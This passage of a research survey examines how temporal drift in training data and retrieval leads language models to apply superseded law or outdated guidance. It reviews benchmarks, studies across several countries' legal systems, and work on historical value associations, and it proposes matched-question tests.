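Suppose 800 pages written before an amendment give a filing deadline of 30 days, and 200 written after it give the current deadline of 60 days. On a random test set of these pages, a model that always answers "30 days" scores about 80%, while one that always answers "60 days" scores about 20%. On a test set of only the pages written after the amendment, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%.

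A chronological split can lower the score even when the right answers stay the same. It lowered the score by about nine points in Chalkidis and Søgaard's tests on British laws.

A chronological split must use the date each text was written. If a developer sorts pages by crawl date instead, many "new" pages will still give the old deadline. The model's pretraining data may also include text from the test period. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) recommends avoiding this overlap where possible. It also recommends testing every combination of training and test period, since results vary so much that a single split can mislead.

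### What makes later text harder to predict

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained pairs of language models on equal amounts of text. In each pair, one model's training set contained only documents from before October 2017, while the other's included some from 2018 and 2019. The table gives each model's perplexity on the same test documents from 2018 and 2019. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

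| Text | Training included the test period | Training ended earlier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The gap widened over the two years. A model with 60% more parameters made better predictions overall but became outdated just as fast.

Much of the difference came from new names and subjects. Predictions got worse fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and they got worse faster for articles on politics and sport than for those on lifestyle. For 287 words that were new or suddenly common, such as "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was 110, compared with 22 for all words. These are mainly changes in P(*x*), the frequency of different inputs.

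Lazaridou and colleagues also tested questions whose answers change, using 438 questions about who held a given government post in a given month. Accuracy on questions about 2019 was substantially lower when the training data ended earlier. But when the prompt included the relevant news article, an extra year of training data made no difference. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair likewise got much better answers when they showed a model the statute.

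### Gradual and sudden changes

Models don't always do worse on later data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets on which models do worse when the data changes, including satellite images split by year. They also tested models that predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. A model trained on reviews from 2000 to 2013 scored at most 1.1 percentage points lower on any later year than one trained on reviews from 2014 to 2018. For Yelp reviews, the largest gap was about three points. They left both time splits out of the benchmark because the gaps were small.

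One likely reason is that the right answers hardly changed, since a review calling a product "terrible" still goes with a low rating. The older Amazon model scored slightly higher on the later reviews than on its training data. Its loss was visible only in comparison with a model trained on the later period.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that tests models on data from later years than the data they were trained on. The table shows some of the results.

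| Task | Accuracy on the training period | Accuracy on later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from American yearbook photos | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Subject of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Category of a scientific paper | 53.8% | 45.9% |

Yao and colleagues tested 13 training methods, and none consistently did better than standard training. One kind of test used a single cut-off date. In the other, they retrained the model at each step and tested it on the next few periods, which is closer to how developers update models.

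The benchmark deliberately includes only gradual changes. Yao and colleagues left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins because performance on it fell suddenly in 2017. A repeal can cause a similar sudden change, so their selection rule would tend to exclude the cases that matter most for superseded law. They also acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't separate changes in the inputs from changes in the right answers.

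### Following a model through monthly updates

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, followed language models through 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained each model on the first month and then updated it with each later one. Testing every version on every month produces a grid of scores. To allow for some months being harder than others, they calculated the *regret*

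R(*i*, *j*) = E(*i*, *j*) − E\*(*j*)

where E(*i*, *j*) is the loss on month *j* of the model updated through month *i*, and E\*(*j*) is the loss of a model trained from scratch on all months. These are the averages for models with 3 billion parameters, where lower is better:

| Method | Older months | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update on new data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
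| Half new data and half old, with a falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retrain from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Mixing in old data almost eliminated forgetting and took less than half the computation of repeated retraining. But the best mixture depended on the subject. Old data improved results on mathematics questions and on NumPy, a long-established programming library, but worsened them on PyTorch, a newer library.

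Li and colleagues removed near-duplicate pages within each month but not across months, because an updated page may differ from the old one in only a few key facts. Deduplicating legal text could likewise discard one version of an amended statute.

One part of TiC-LM comes closer to the problem of superseded rules by separating Wikipedia facts that changed between monthly versions from facts that stayed the same. It uses perplexity to measure how well a model predicts the names in each group. When a model was updated only on new data, the average regret for later months was 0.072 for changed facts and 0.056 for unchanged ones. But perplexity doesn't show which answer a model would give to a user, and Li and colleagues could not find accuracy tests that gave a clear enough signal.

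Users' questions change as well. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned models on real chatbot conversations from different periods, places and groups of users. In one test on prompts from month 7, a model trained on conversations from the first few months lost 53% of head-to-head comparisons to a model trained on data up to that month, and tied 15%. This too tests changing inputs, and it doesn't show whether the right answer to any question had changed.

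### Drift in web text from 2013 to 2025

In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues measured how web text changes in three widely used training corpora: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). Documents became longer and easier to compress. The mix of topics, the mix of parts of speech and the average document embedding all moved steadily away from their 2013 values. Within a single corpus, the average embedding moved about as far over the years as DCLM-Baseline was from Nemotron-CC in 2013.

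To test whether the drift matters for training, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each corpus. If L(*s*, *t*) is the loss on text from year *t* of a model trained on year *s*, the *excess loss* is

ΔL(*s*, *t*) = L(*s*, *t*) − L(*t*, *t*).

For example, the excess loss of the 2014 model on 2020 text is its loss on that text minus the 2020 model's loss on the same text. The subtraction matters because text from some years is harder for every model to predict.

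Excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and testing, and it was greater when the training year came first. A model trained on 2014 data and tested on 2020 data therefore tends to have higher excess loss than one trained on 2020 data and tested on 2014 data. Developers always face the first case, because they train on past text for future users.

### The wider crawl of 2017

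The sharpest yearly change in all three corpora came in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. Thomas and colleagues point out that this coincided with a change in what Common Crawl collected. In its notice for the January 2017 crawl, Common Crawl reported adding pages within two links of the top million websites on a list from the company Alexa.

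Common Crawl continued the expansion that year, adding 600 million addresses to its March crawl that were found within two links of the home pages of the top 8 million hosts. Another crawl used link data from February to April, started from the top 50 million hosts, and added over 550 million new addresses. Li and colleagues found that the shares of Wikipedia and news pages in their data dropped sharply in 2017.

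A benchmark that trains on pages from before 2017 and tests on later ones therefore partly measures how well a model handles different websites. Wider crawling may also explain some of the asymmetry in excess loss, since training on the broader collection exposes a model to more kinds of site. A developer can reduce the problem by using the same websites for both periods, though this leaves out sites that are new or have closed.

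### Predicting next year's score

A benchmark score usually averages results on questions from many years. Thomas and colleagues tested how well this average predicts a model's score on the next year's questions. They used 12 dated datasets and 19 open models, counting six a second time in a reasoning mode. The table shows the average error of three kinds of forecast, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Next year | Next month |
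|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Most recent score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2, a model for predicting time series | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Simply using the most recent yearly score reduced the error by about a third. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse over time at predicting scientific citations but better on questions about the news, so later questions were not always harder.

Relying on old scores can also lead to choosing the wrong model. In a test of sorting scientific papers by category, Llama 3.1 70B had the best average of past scores in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3 32B in reasoning mode performed best in 10 of them. In the monthly results, using the previous month's score gave smaller errors than using the long-run average but was worse for picking the best model, because most of the improvement was the same for every model and so did not affect their ranking.

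Recent tests also help in choosing training data. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on the full history of data with models trained on five years of it. The model that scored better on the latest yearly test was also better the following year in 97% of cases. For a five-year-old test on general web text, this was true in only 51% of cases, which is close to chance.

One of the 12 datasets covers law, but it doesn't test for superseded law. The model reads a passage from a court opinion with a citation removed and decides whether a given earlier case is the one cited. The wrong options are similar cases that the court did not cite at that point. A model can get every item right without knowing whether any of these cases has since been overruled.

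### Why a single score can miss an old rule

A score on later text combines new vocabulary, new subjects and changed answers, and the changed answers may make up a tiny part of it. Suppose that one word in 10,000 depends on a rule that has changed. An up-to-date model gives the correct word a probability of 90%, and an outdated one gives it 1%. If the models are otherwise identical, the outdated model's average loss is higher by

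ln(0.90 / 0.01) / 10,000 = 0.00045

which raises its perplexity by less than 0.05%. In the experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, training that ended too early raised perplexity by 6% to 16%. A developer could therefore improve a model's score by adding recent news while it continued to state every repealed rule as current law.

Conversely, a model that gives correct answers about current law may do badly on recent text because the names of new ministers and companies were not in its training data. These benchmarks can show that a model performs worse on later text, but developers need a different test to find out whether its answers still present superseded rules as current.

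### Matched questions with unchanged controls

A better test would ask about rules that changed on a known date and compare the answers with those for rules that did not change. Each question would keep the same wording apart from the date. For example, a question about the Fair Housing Act could be, "In [year], did the act forbid a landlord to reject a tenant because of [reason]?"

| Reason | 1980 | 2000 |
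|---|---|---|
| The tenant's race | Yes | Yes |
| Having children | No | Yes |
| The tenant's occupation | No | No |

The middle row tests the change that Congress made in 1988. A model that answers "no" for both years has kept the old rule, and one that answers "yes" for both has applied the new rule to the past. The other two rows are controls, and both are needed because a model that always answered "yes" would get the first one right. The test should also include rules that changed from "yes" to "no", such as whether courts would enforce a racial covenant.

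Each question should also appear without a year, since most users don't give one. The right answer is then the current law.

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) shows why the test needs two dates and constant wording. A small model correctly named Nawaz Sharif as Pakistan's prime minister in 1992, but gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. When the researchers removed the year from dated questions, six other models still correctly answered more than half of the questions they had previously got right. A correct answer for one date is therefore weak evidence that a model used the date. The models lost 28% to 50% of their correct answers when a phrase such as "five years ago" replaced the year, and even moving the year to the start of the question slightly changed their scores.

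Suppose a developer tests 200 changed rules and 200 unchanged ones, with these invented results:

| Rules | Correct for the earlier date | Correct for the later date |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 88% |
| Changed | 86% | 60% |

Accuracy fell by 2 points on the unchanged rules and by 26 on the changed ones. The 24-point difference estimates how much accuracy fell because the answers had changed. If all the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a much smaller test would be of little use.

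The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise similar. The controls should come from the same country and area of law as the changed rules, and people should have written about both roughly as often before the change. The changes should also be well before the model's knowledge cutoff, or its training data may not include the new rule. Questions with numerical answers help separate outdated answers from other errors. If a deadline rose from 30 days to 60, an answer of 30 suggests that the model learned the old rule, while an answer of 45 is some other error.

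Parts of this design already exist. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) introduced a set of questions about facts that change from year to year. TiC-LM separates changed facts from unchanged ones, and *ChronoCulture* (2026) does something similar with survey answers from two periods. Benchmarks of statute versions can supply changed rules. No published test seems to combine these parts to check whether cleaning the training data worked.

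To test whether cleaning worked, the developer would train two models on data that differs only in how the flagged passages are handled, then give both the same questions. The model trained on cleaned data should be more accurate on changed rules for the later date. If it were less accurate for the earlier date, that would mean it had lost knowledge of past law. The test should use rules that played no part in building or checking the filter, because otherwise a good result might apply only to rules the developer already knew about.

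## Testing which version of the law a model applies

A model can wrongly apply old law to new facts, for example by telling a German tenant today that an objection to a notice of termination needs a handwritten signature, which the law stopped requiring in 2025. It can also wrongly apply new law to old facts. Since 24 August 2017, German police have been able to order a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking a judge. If an officer did so in March 2017 while a judge was available, the order was unlawful, but a model that relies on the current text will classify it as lawful.

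In 2026, researchers tested models for one or both errors on questions about Thai, German, Chinese, French and Indian law. Anyone who cleans training data needs to know which error a model makes, because removing old text could improve its answers about the present but worsen its answers about the past.

### How much cited law has changed

Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the law cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law as it stood on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had changed or disappeared since the ruling.

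| Court | Decisions | Cite law that has since changed |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 51,566 | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 2,025 | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts | 101,315 | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 1,744 | 23.3% |

A decision goes in the last column if even one section it cites has changed, so these figures overstate how much of the law has changed. In the NitiBench+ benchmark, which draws on the Supreme Court, the Constitutional Court and the Supreme Administrative Court, 71% of the cases cite some law that has changed, but 65% of the individual citations are still current.

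Benchmarks go out of date too. The team's earlier benchmark used Thai statutes from 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations to the Civil and Commercial Code no longer matched the law. One was to the section on the minimum age for marriage, which Thailand's marriage equality act amended in 2025.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, but only 10 give a full date for every item and only 9 record which version of a statute an answer relies on. The German and Chinese benchmarks described below, both among the 53, grade a model on the version it used, so the team's conclusion that none does is slightly too strong. On the great majority, though, a model could quote a repealed text without losing points.

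### One case with two texts

NitiBench+ has 1,670 cases from three courts. For each section a court relied on, it stores both the text in force on the day of the decision and the current text, if there is one. The researchers can therefore give a model the same case twice and change only the version of the law.

In a 2014 case, an insured woman's sister claimed a lump sum, and the court relied on section 77 *quater* of the Social Security Act. Given the 1999 text, which was in force in 2014, a model answered that a sister is not among the heirs, as the court had held, but given the 2015 text, it answered that the sister was first in line. Both answers are based on the same section, so a test that checks only section numbers can't tell them apart.

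Three AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 10 on the Thai bar exam's scale, and the median was the final score. An answer with the wrong verdict could get at most 4 points. The table shows how much the average score of 13 open-weight models fell when they were given the current text.

| What happened to the cited law | Cases | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amendment that changed only the wording | 331 | 0.00 |
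| Amendment that changed the relevant rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

The average loss for all amended law was 0.25 points. The 0.79-point loss for repealed law measures something slightly different. A repealed section has no current text, so the models had to work without it, and the loss comes from a missing law rather than a misleading one.

The size of an amendment did not reliably predict its effect. Amendments that changed only the wording had no effect, even when they were long. One edit to Thailand's divorce law, for example, replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" but kept the equal division of property. In the Bankruptcy Act, a protection for good-faith buyers had applied to "the two preceding sections". A small edit limited it to one of them, which removed the protection in the case before the court.

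Most of the loss came from weaker reasoning, so a test that checks only verdicts would miss most of it. In cases on amended law, the models agreed with the court 59.2% of the time when given the text then in force and 57.6% when given the current text. For repealed law, the figures were 58.4% and 53.9%.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues call these effects modest, since giving a model any legal text added 0.8 to 2.4 points. But stronger models lost more. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, probably because it made more use of the text.

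The researchers did not repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models, which they tested only on the law in force. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 with a search tool, so the best models have already learned a good deal of Thai law. But narcotics was one of the three lowest-scoring fields across all 33 models on the leaderboard, and 69 of the 74 narcotics cases were decided under law that has since been repealed.

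This experiment shows what the wrong text costs once a model has it. It doesn't show which version a model would choose for itself.

### Recent amendments and old facts in Germany

Prior and colleagues tested models for both errors using German statutes. They asked 115 questions about amendments made after a model's cutoff and 113 about older events governed by an earlier version of a single provision. Another 84 questions about older events required several provisions.

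The table shows how often the models reached a fully correct outcome, excluding questions with several provisions. In the last column, the system took the date from the question and searched only provisions valid on that date.

| Model | From memory | With web search | With search by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amendments after the cutoff* | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% |
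| *Older events* | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% |

The 40% for ChatGPT-5.1 is worse than it looks because many of the questions ask whether something was lawful, and a guess on those would be right about half the time. None of the model's answers got full marks for legal reasoning, and only 14% got full marks for using the right version of the law. The models were instructed to say when they lacked enough information, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 did 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. Otherwise, the models mostly applied the superseded provision confidently.

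Searching by date fixed much of this problem. For ChatGPT-5.1, the share of answers with full marks for using the right version of the law rose from 14% to 75%. About half of the answers still did not get full marks for reasoning, so finding the right text did not guarantee a good argument.

Ordinary web search was less reliable. It scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, probably because search engines favour recent pages. The researchers found no significant difference between the two periods when the models worked without web search, so they describe the evidence as mixed on whether the models themselves are biased towards newer law.

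A language model graded the answers, and a legal expert who scored 192 of them mostly agreed with it.

### China's Civil Code

Much stronger evidence that models prefer new law comes from China, where a Civil Code replaced several older statutes on 1 January 2021. Courts still apply the old statutes to many earlier events. For example, a court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may have to apply the law in force in 2016.

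*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the old statutes and half the Code. Nine models received samples of these cases, each with the facts and the plaintiff's claims but without the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that applied. The score for each case was

score = provisions cited in the right version / all provisions cited by the court or the model.

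Suppose the court applied two sections of the old Contract Law. A model names the old version of one, the Civil Code version of the other, and an irrelevant third provision. The model scores 1/3.

All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the Civil Code and below 25% on cases under the old statutes. In 69% to 94% of its errors, each model applied the Code to a case that older law governed. At most 14% of errors came from applying older law to a case that the Code governed.

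The models had the relevant knowledge. When the researchers showed them a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an older statute, they were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of questions about when the Code applies to earlier events. More reasoning rarely helped. It did help to briefly remind the models to consider when the events took place and whether the new law applied retroactively, without telling them which version to choose.

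| Model | Old-law cases, no reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1–3% | 10–13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13–15% | 47–50% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 24% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 2% | 35% |

The ranges cover different levels of reasoning effort. The improvements are large, but the researchers tested the reminder only on old-law cases. It may have led the models to take dates into account, or it may only have made them more likely to apply old law, which would lower their accuracy on cases under the Code.

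Other benchmarks help separate knowing a law from knowing when to apply it. In one task from *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, a model must recite an article of law as it stood on a given date, which tests only knowledge. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a Korean benchmark, describes a change in the law and a past judgment, and the model must choose which of three periods a court could have reached that result in. A model can answer without having memorised the change, so this mainly tests application. *LexKairos* (2026) covers both abilities in Chinese law with nine tasks.

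### French tax rates

The standard rate of French corporate income tax is a simple example of an answer that depends on the date. It was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and it has been 25% since 2022. All these rates appeared in the same article of the tax code, Article 219.

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 32,436 versions of French tax articles and wrote 209 questions about figures that applied on particular dates. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both the right article and the exact figure. Averaged over 11 models, the results were:

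- 3.0% from memory
- 2.7% when the models read the current version of the right article
- 98.3% when the system searched for the article and supplied the version for the date in the question

The researchers acknowledge that much of this large contrast comes from how they chose the questions. They dropped every question that any of the models answered correctly in four attempts. They also dropped questions if the current article still contained the old figure, except for one they kept as a check. The two low scores therefore do not measure how often models get French tax law wrong.

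The selection even removed the best-known rates. Cymbler and colleagues open with a question about the corporate tax rate that they say a leading model would get wrong, but later list that rate among those that such models reliably memorise.

The 98.3% result is more informative because it shows that even weaker models can extract the right figure once they have the right version of the law. The task was fairly easy, though, because the questions stated the relevant date and 84% of them named the article. In the Chinese cases, a model first has to work out which event determines the applicable law, and a search filter can't do that by itself.

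### India's 2018 amendment

Before 2018, Indian judges had wide discretion over whether to order someone to carry out a contract or only to pay damages. The Specific Relief (Amendment) Act made ordering performance the general rule, with exceptions. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 anonymised disputes based on established cases. Ten of the disputes concerned this amendment and related developments.

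| System | Correct on the other 50 | Correct on the 10 about the amendment | Wrong answers given with confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 46 | 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 40 | 6 | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 36 | 5 | 19 of 19 |

The researchers suggest that the chatbots applied old rules because decades of earlier judgments outweigh the recent statute in the training data. They call this "precedent overfitting". They say they could not establish the cause because they could not observe the models' internal workings or how the systems ranked search results.

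Ten cases are too few to show even that the amendment made the questions harder. A score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 93%. Each chatbot got only one more case right on the ten cases about damages and contract terms, where the law had not changed in this way.

Some of the errors were unrelated to old law. In one case, a buyer hired a replacement without warning the seller. The amended act requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity gave a seven-day period that appears in neither version. In another, Meta AI treated the question of whether the amendment covers earlier contracts as settled. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, but recalled that judgment in 2024, which left the question open.

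There is also some evidence that models make old-law errors when predicting court judgments. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, describes an earlier benchmark, LawShift, which tests whether models adjust their predictions when a statute changes. According to that description, leading models failed to account for the new provisions and relied on older legal concepts from their training data. Like John and colleagues' explanation, this doesn't establish that the amount of old text caused the errors.

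### Three causes of the same wrong answer

If a legislature raises a filing deadline from 30 days to 60 and a chatbot still tells users they have 30, the error has at least three possible causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The new law came after the cutoff | The model's training data ends before the change | Newer training data, or a search of current law |
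| Old text outnumbers new text | The training data has eight pages with the old deadline and two with the new one | Removing, down-weighting or labelling the old pages |
| Search returned an old document | The model would have said 60, but it read a leaflet from 2015 | Validity dates in the search index, or a filter |

A developer can rule out some of these causes fairly easily. If the chatbot gives the right answer with search switched off, the retrieved document caused the error. If it still answers 30, the developer can compare the date of the change with the model's cutoff. The stated cutoff may be misleading, because a model's knowledge of a particular source can end years earlier. If the change came long before the cutoff, an excess of old text is a plausible cause.

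The Chinese results show that a model can learn both versions of a law and apply the wrong one, so the developer should also ask the model directly whether the deadline has changed. If it describes the change correctly but still answers the ordinary question with 30 days, it did learn the new rule.

The German questions about recent amendments were designed to isolate the effect of a training cutoff. When the models answered without search, search results could not cause errors, and the new law was too recent to be in the training data. Removing old text from that data would not have helped much, because the new rule would still have been missing.

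### When a search result makes a correct model wrong

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) isolated the effect of an outdated search result. They collected 317 changes in official rules or advice, 100 of them in law and the rest in medicine, software and the policies of online platforms. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies under *Chevron*.

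The researchers first asked each question without any document and kept only those a model answered correctly. They then gave it a short, genuine piece of outdated guidance and asked again. Their measure is

poisoning rate = answers that became wrong / answers that were right without the document.

This excludes errors from the training data, because the model has already shown that it can give the current answer.

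When the prompt didn't say how to use the document, the outdated guidance overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt said to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. With this instruction, the rate ranged from 17% to 91% across four open models and all four subjects. The models followed matching up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, so they often relied on the document they were given whether or not it was still valid.

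Most of these models date from 2024, but a better model was not necessarily safer. In a separate test, outdated guidance overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct answers to medical questions.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether supplying dates solves the problem. For 50 of the changes, they kept the old document and the question the same and altered only the date on which the model was supposed to answer, so that the guidance was still valid on one date but not on the other. The models changed their answers only a little. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen 72B gave the right answer for both dates in all 50 cases. Llama 70B did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

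A legal database should therefore record when a document's rule ended, as well as the document's date. For example, the entry for a 2015 leaflet might show that its rule ended in 2019. Ranking search results partly by date reduced the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

The system can also apply the filter before the model receives anything, as in the German study and as the Thai researchers recommend. In the Thai tests, searching the law in force on the decision date instead of current law recovered 0.47 of the points lost on repealed law and 0.11 of those lost on amended law. The gain was limited because even this search succeeded only 48% of the time in finding the sections the court had used.

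### Isolating the effect of training data

Researchers disagree about which version of the law dominates training data. John and colleagues suspect that old judgments outnumber recent law. Cymbler and colleagues argue that training data contains too much current law, which would explain why models apply it to the past. Each team could be right about different rules, but neither counted the training passages that reflect each version.

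The Chinese study comes closest to a useful test, because the Civil Code took effect well before recent models' cutoffs and the models did not use search. Its results are hard to explain by an excess of old text, which should have made the models apply old law too often. But the results don't show that the training data contained more text about the Code than about the old law, because a model might have learned during post-training to treat the latest law as the default.

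To isolate the effect, a developer would have to vary the training data itself. Take a rule that changed long before the cutoff and train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of old and new pages, keeping the total the same. Then ask about the present with search switched off. If the models simply reproduce the frequencies in their training data, they should give the old answer about as often as this:

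| Old pages | New pages | Expected share of old answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |

The main result is whether the model gives the old answer less often as the share of old pages falls; the exact percentages matter less. If the rate hardly changes, removing more old pages is unlikely to help. Comparing answers to the matched questions about changed and unchanged rules would show whether removing old pages had also affected the model's other legal knowledge. No one seems to have published this experiment for law.

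The order of the documents has to stay the same too. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) trained models on 428,000 Ukrainian court decisions from three periods. Retraining general-purpose models in date order did not make them forget what they had learned from earlier periods, but retraining in reverse order caused severe forgetting. If one model happened to be trained on the new pages last, a developer could mistake an effect of the order for an effect of the mixture.

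A cheaper option is to use an existing model whose training data is public. For several hundred changed rules, the developer would count the passages that state the old and new versions, then check whether the model gives the old answer more often when old passages make up a larger share. This would show only a correlation, because rules with little new text may also be obscure or have changed recently.

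Either version should include questions about past events as well as present ones.

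## What models trained on historical text say about values

A model trained only on text from before 1931 should answer that American courts enforce racial covenants, because at that time they did. That answer doesn't show whether the model approves of the covenants. Developers who want to remove old text because of its values as well as its law need to know how much such text shapes the moral views a model expresses. The evidence ranges from word associations in old books to models trained only on old text, and much of it measures stereotypes or style rather than moral judgements.

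### Stereotypes in word embeddings

The earliest of these studies used word embeddings, which give similar lists of numbers to words with similar neighbours. If the list for "nurse" is closer to the lists for female words than to those for male words, the text associates nursing with women. Garg and colleagues used this method in 2018 to trace a century of gender and ethnic stereotypes.

Embeddings describe a body of text, so they are more useful as history than as a test of what a chatbot would answer. Their results can also depend on the settings. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, ran the same algorithm on bestselling novels from the 1950s and counted 5, 10 or 15 words as neighbours. "Nurse" was closer to women than to men at all three settings. When they compared men with non-binary people, the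 direction flipped as the number of neighbours grew. One problem is that "they" can refer to a non-binary person or to a group.

The method also placed "murderer" closer to women than to men. When the researchers instead fine-tuned language models on novels and asked them to continue a sentence about catching a murderer, the models named a man in 58% to 85% of answers and a woman in at most 5%. An embedding captures which words occur together but not who did what to whom, so the method may have placed "murderer" closer to women because they often appear near the word as victims.

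### Novels from seven decades

Fine-tuning a modern model on old text lets researchers ask about things the text seldom mentions. Madhusudan and colleagues collected BookPAGE, 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019, with 64 to 97 per decade. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B on each decade separately. Each fine-tuned model then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times per sentence. GPT-4 sorted the answers by the kind of person they described and was right in 46 of 50 test cases.

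The table gives the results for Llama. Many answers fitted no category, so the percentages are low.

| Novels from | CEO is a woman | Woman's partner is a woman | Mathematician is Black | Islam linked to defacing a monument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 2% | 28% | 22% |
| 1960s | 4% | 0% | 26% | 34% |
| 1970s | 8% | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 1980s | 4% | 0% | 22% | 36% |
| 1990s | 12% | 6% | 28% | 26% |
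| 2000s | 12% | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| 2010s | 22% | 12% | 6% | 48% |

All seven models started from the same Llama model, so the differences between decades probably come from the novels. But each percentage is based on only 50 answers. The rise in female chief executives from 8% to 22% is a change from 4 answers to 11, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. Madhusudan and colleagues link the rise between the 1980s and the 1990s to third-wave feminism, but that is a change from 2 answers to 6. They also suggest that the September 2001 attacks explain the 2000s rise in the last column, but that figure was already 36% in the 1980s, compared with 38% in the 2000s.

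Collecting more answers would remove only some of the uncertainty, because the researchers trained one Llama model per decade, and a different set of 80 novels from the same years might have given different results.

Not all of the changes run from old prejudice to modern equality. The number of answers with a Black mathematician fell from 14 to 3, which is unlikely to be chance. On this measure, a developer who removed the older novels to reduce prejudice could make the model worse.

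All these results are about associations. A model can associate chief executives with men without generating claims that women shouldn't run companies, and a novelist may describe a company run by men in order to criticise it.

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the books, rather than the choice of model, drive these associations, because all three models gave similar answers. For example, they described a nurse as a woman in 69% to 73% of cases, but this is weak evidence because a model trained on ordinary web text would probably do the same. The models agreed much less about the top student in a physics class, who was a woman in 47% of Gemini's answers, 34% of Llama's and 15% of Mixtral's.

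Like the historical models in *ProgressGym*, each of these models had learned from modern text before it was fine-tuned. They therefore show how old text changes a modern model, but not what a model would be like without modern text.

### Does old text match old surveys?

Surveys offer a more direct check on attitudes. *When More Data Is Not Enough* further trained versions of BERT on English text from individual decades between the 1910s and the 2010s. It compared each version's gender associations with survey answers and with the proportions of men and women in various occupations.

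The paper also tested whether the amount of text explains the match. Some versions were trained on text from the 1950s plus a growing number of later decades. If more text improved the match, these versions should have matched a 1950s survey better as decades were added. They didn't, and they behaved much like the versions trained on single decades.

Text from the same decade as a survey did not always match it best. Agreement between text and surveys rose and fell, apparently with a delay after major historical events. For occupations, the pattern across the versions of BERT was almost the same whether the study used job figures from the 1950s, the 1970s or the 1990s. The study interprets this as a sign that text reflects lasting ideas about men's and women's work more than the attitudes of a particular decade.

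This is a problem for filtering values by date. A cutoff at 1960 would remove text from the 1950s, but books from the 1960s may still contain many of the same attitudes.

### Models trained from scratch

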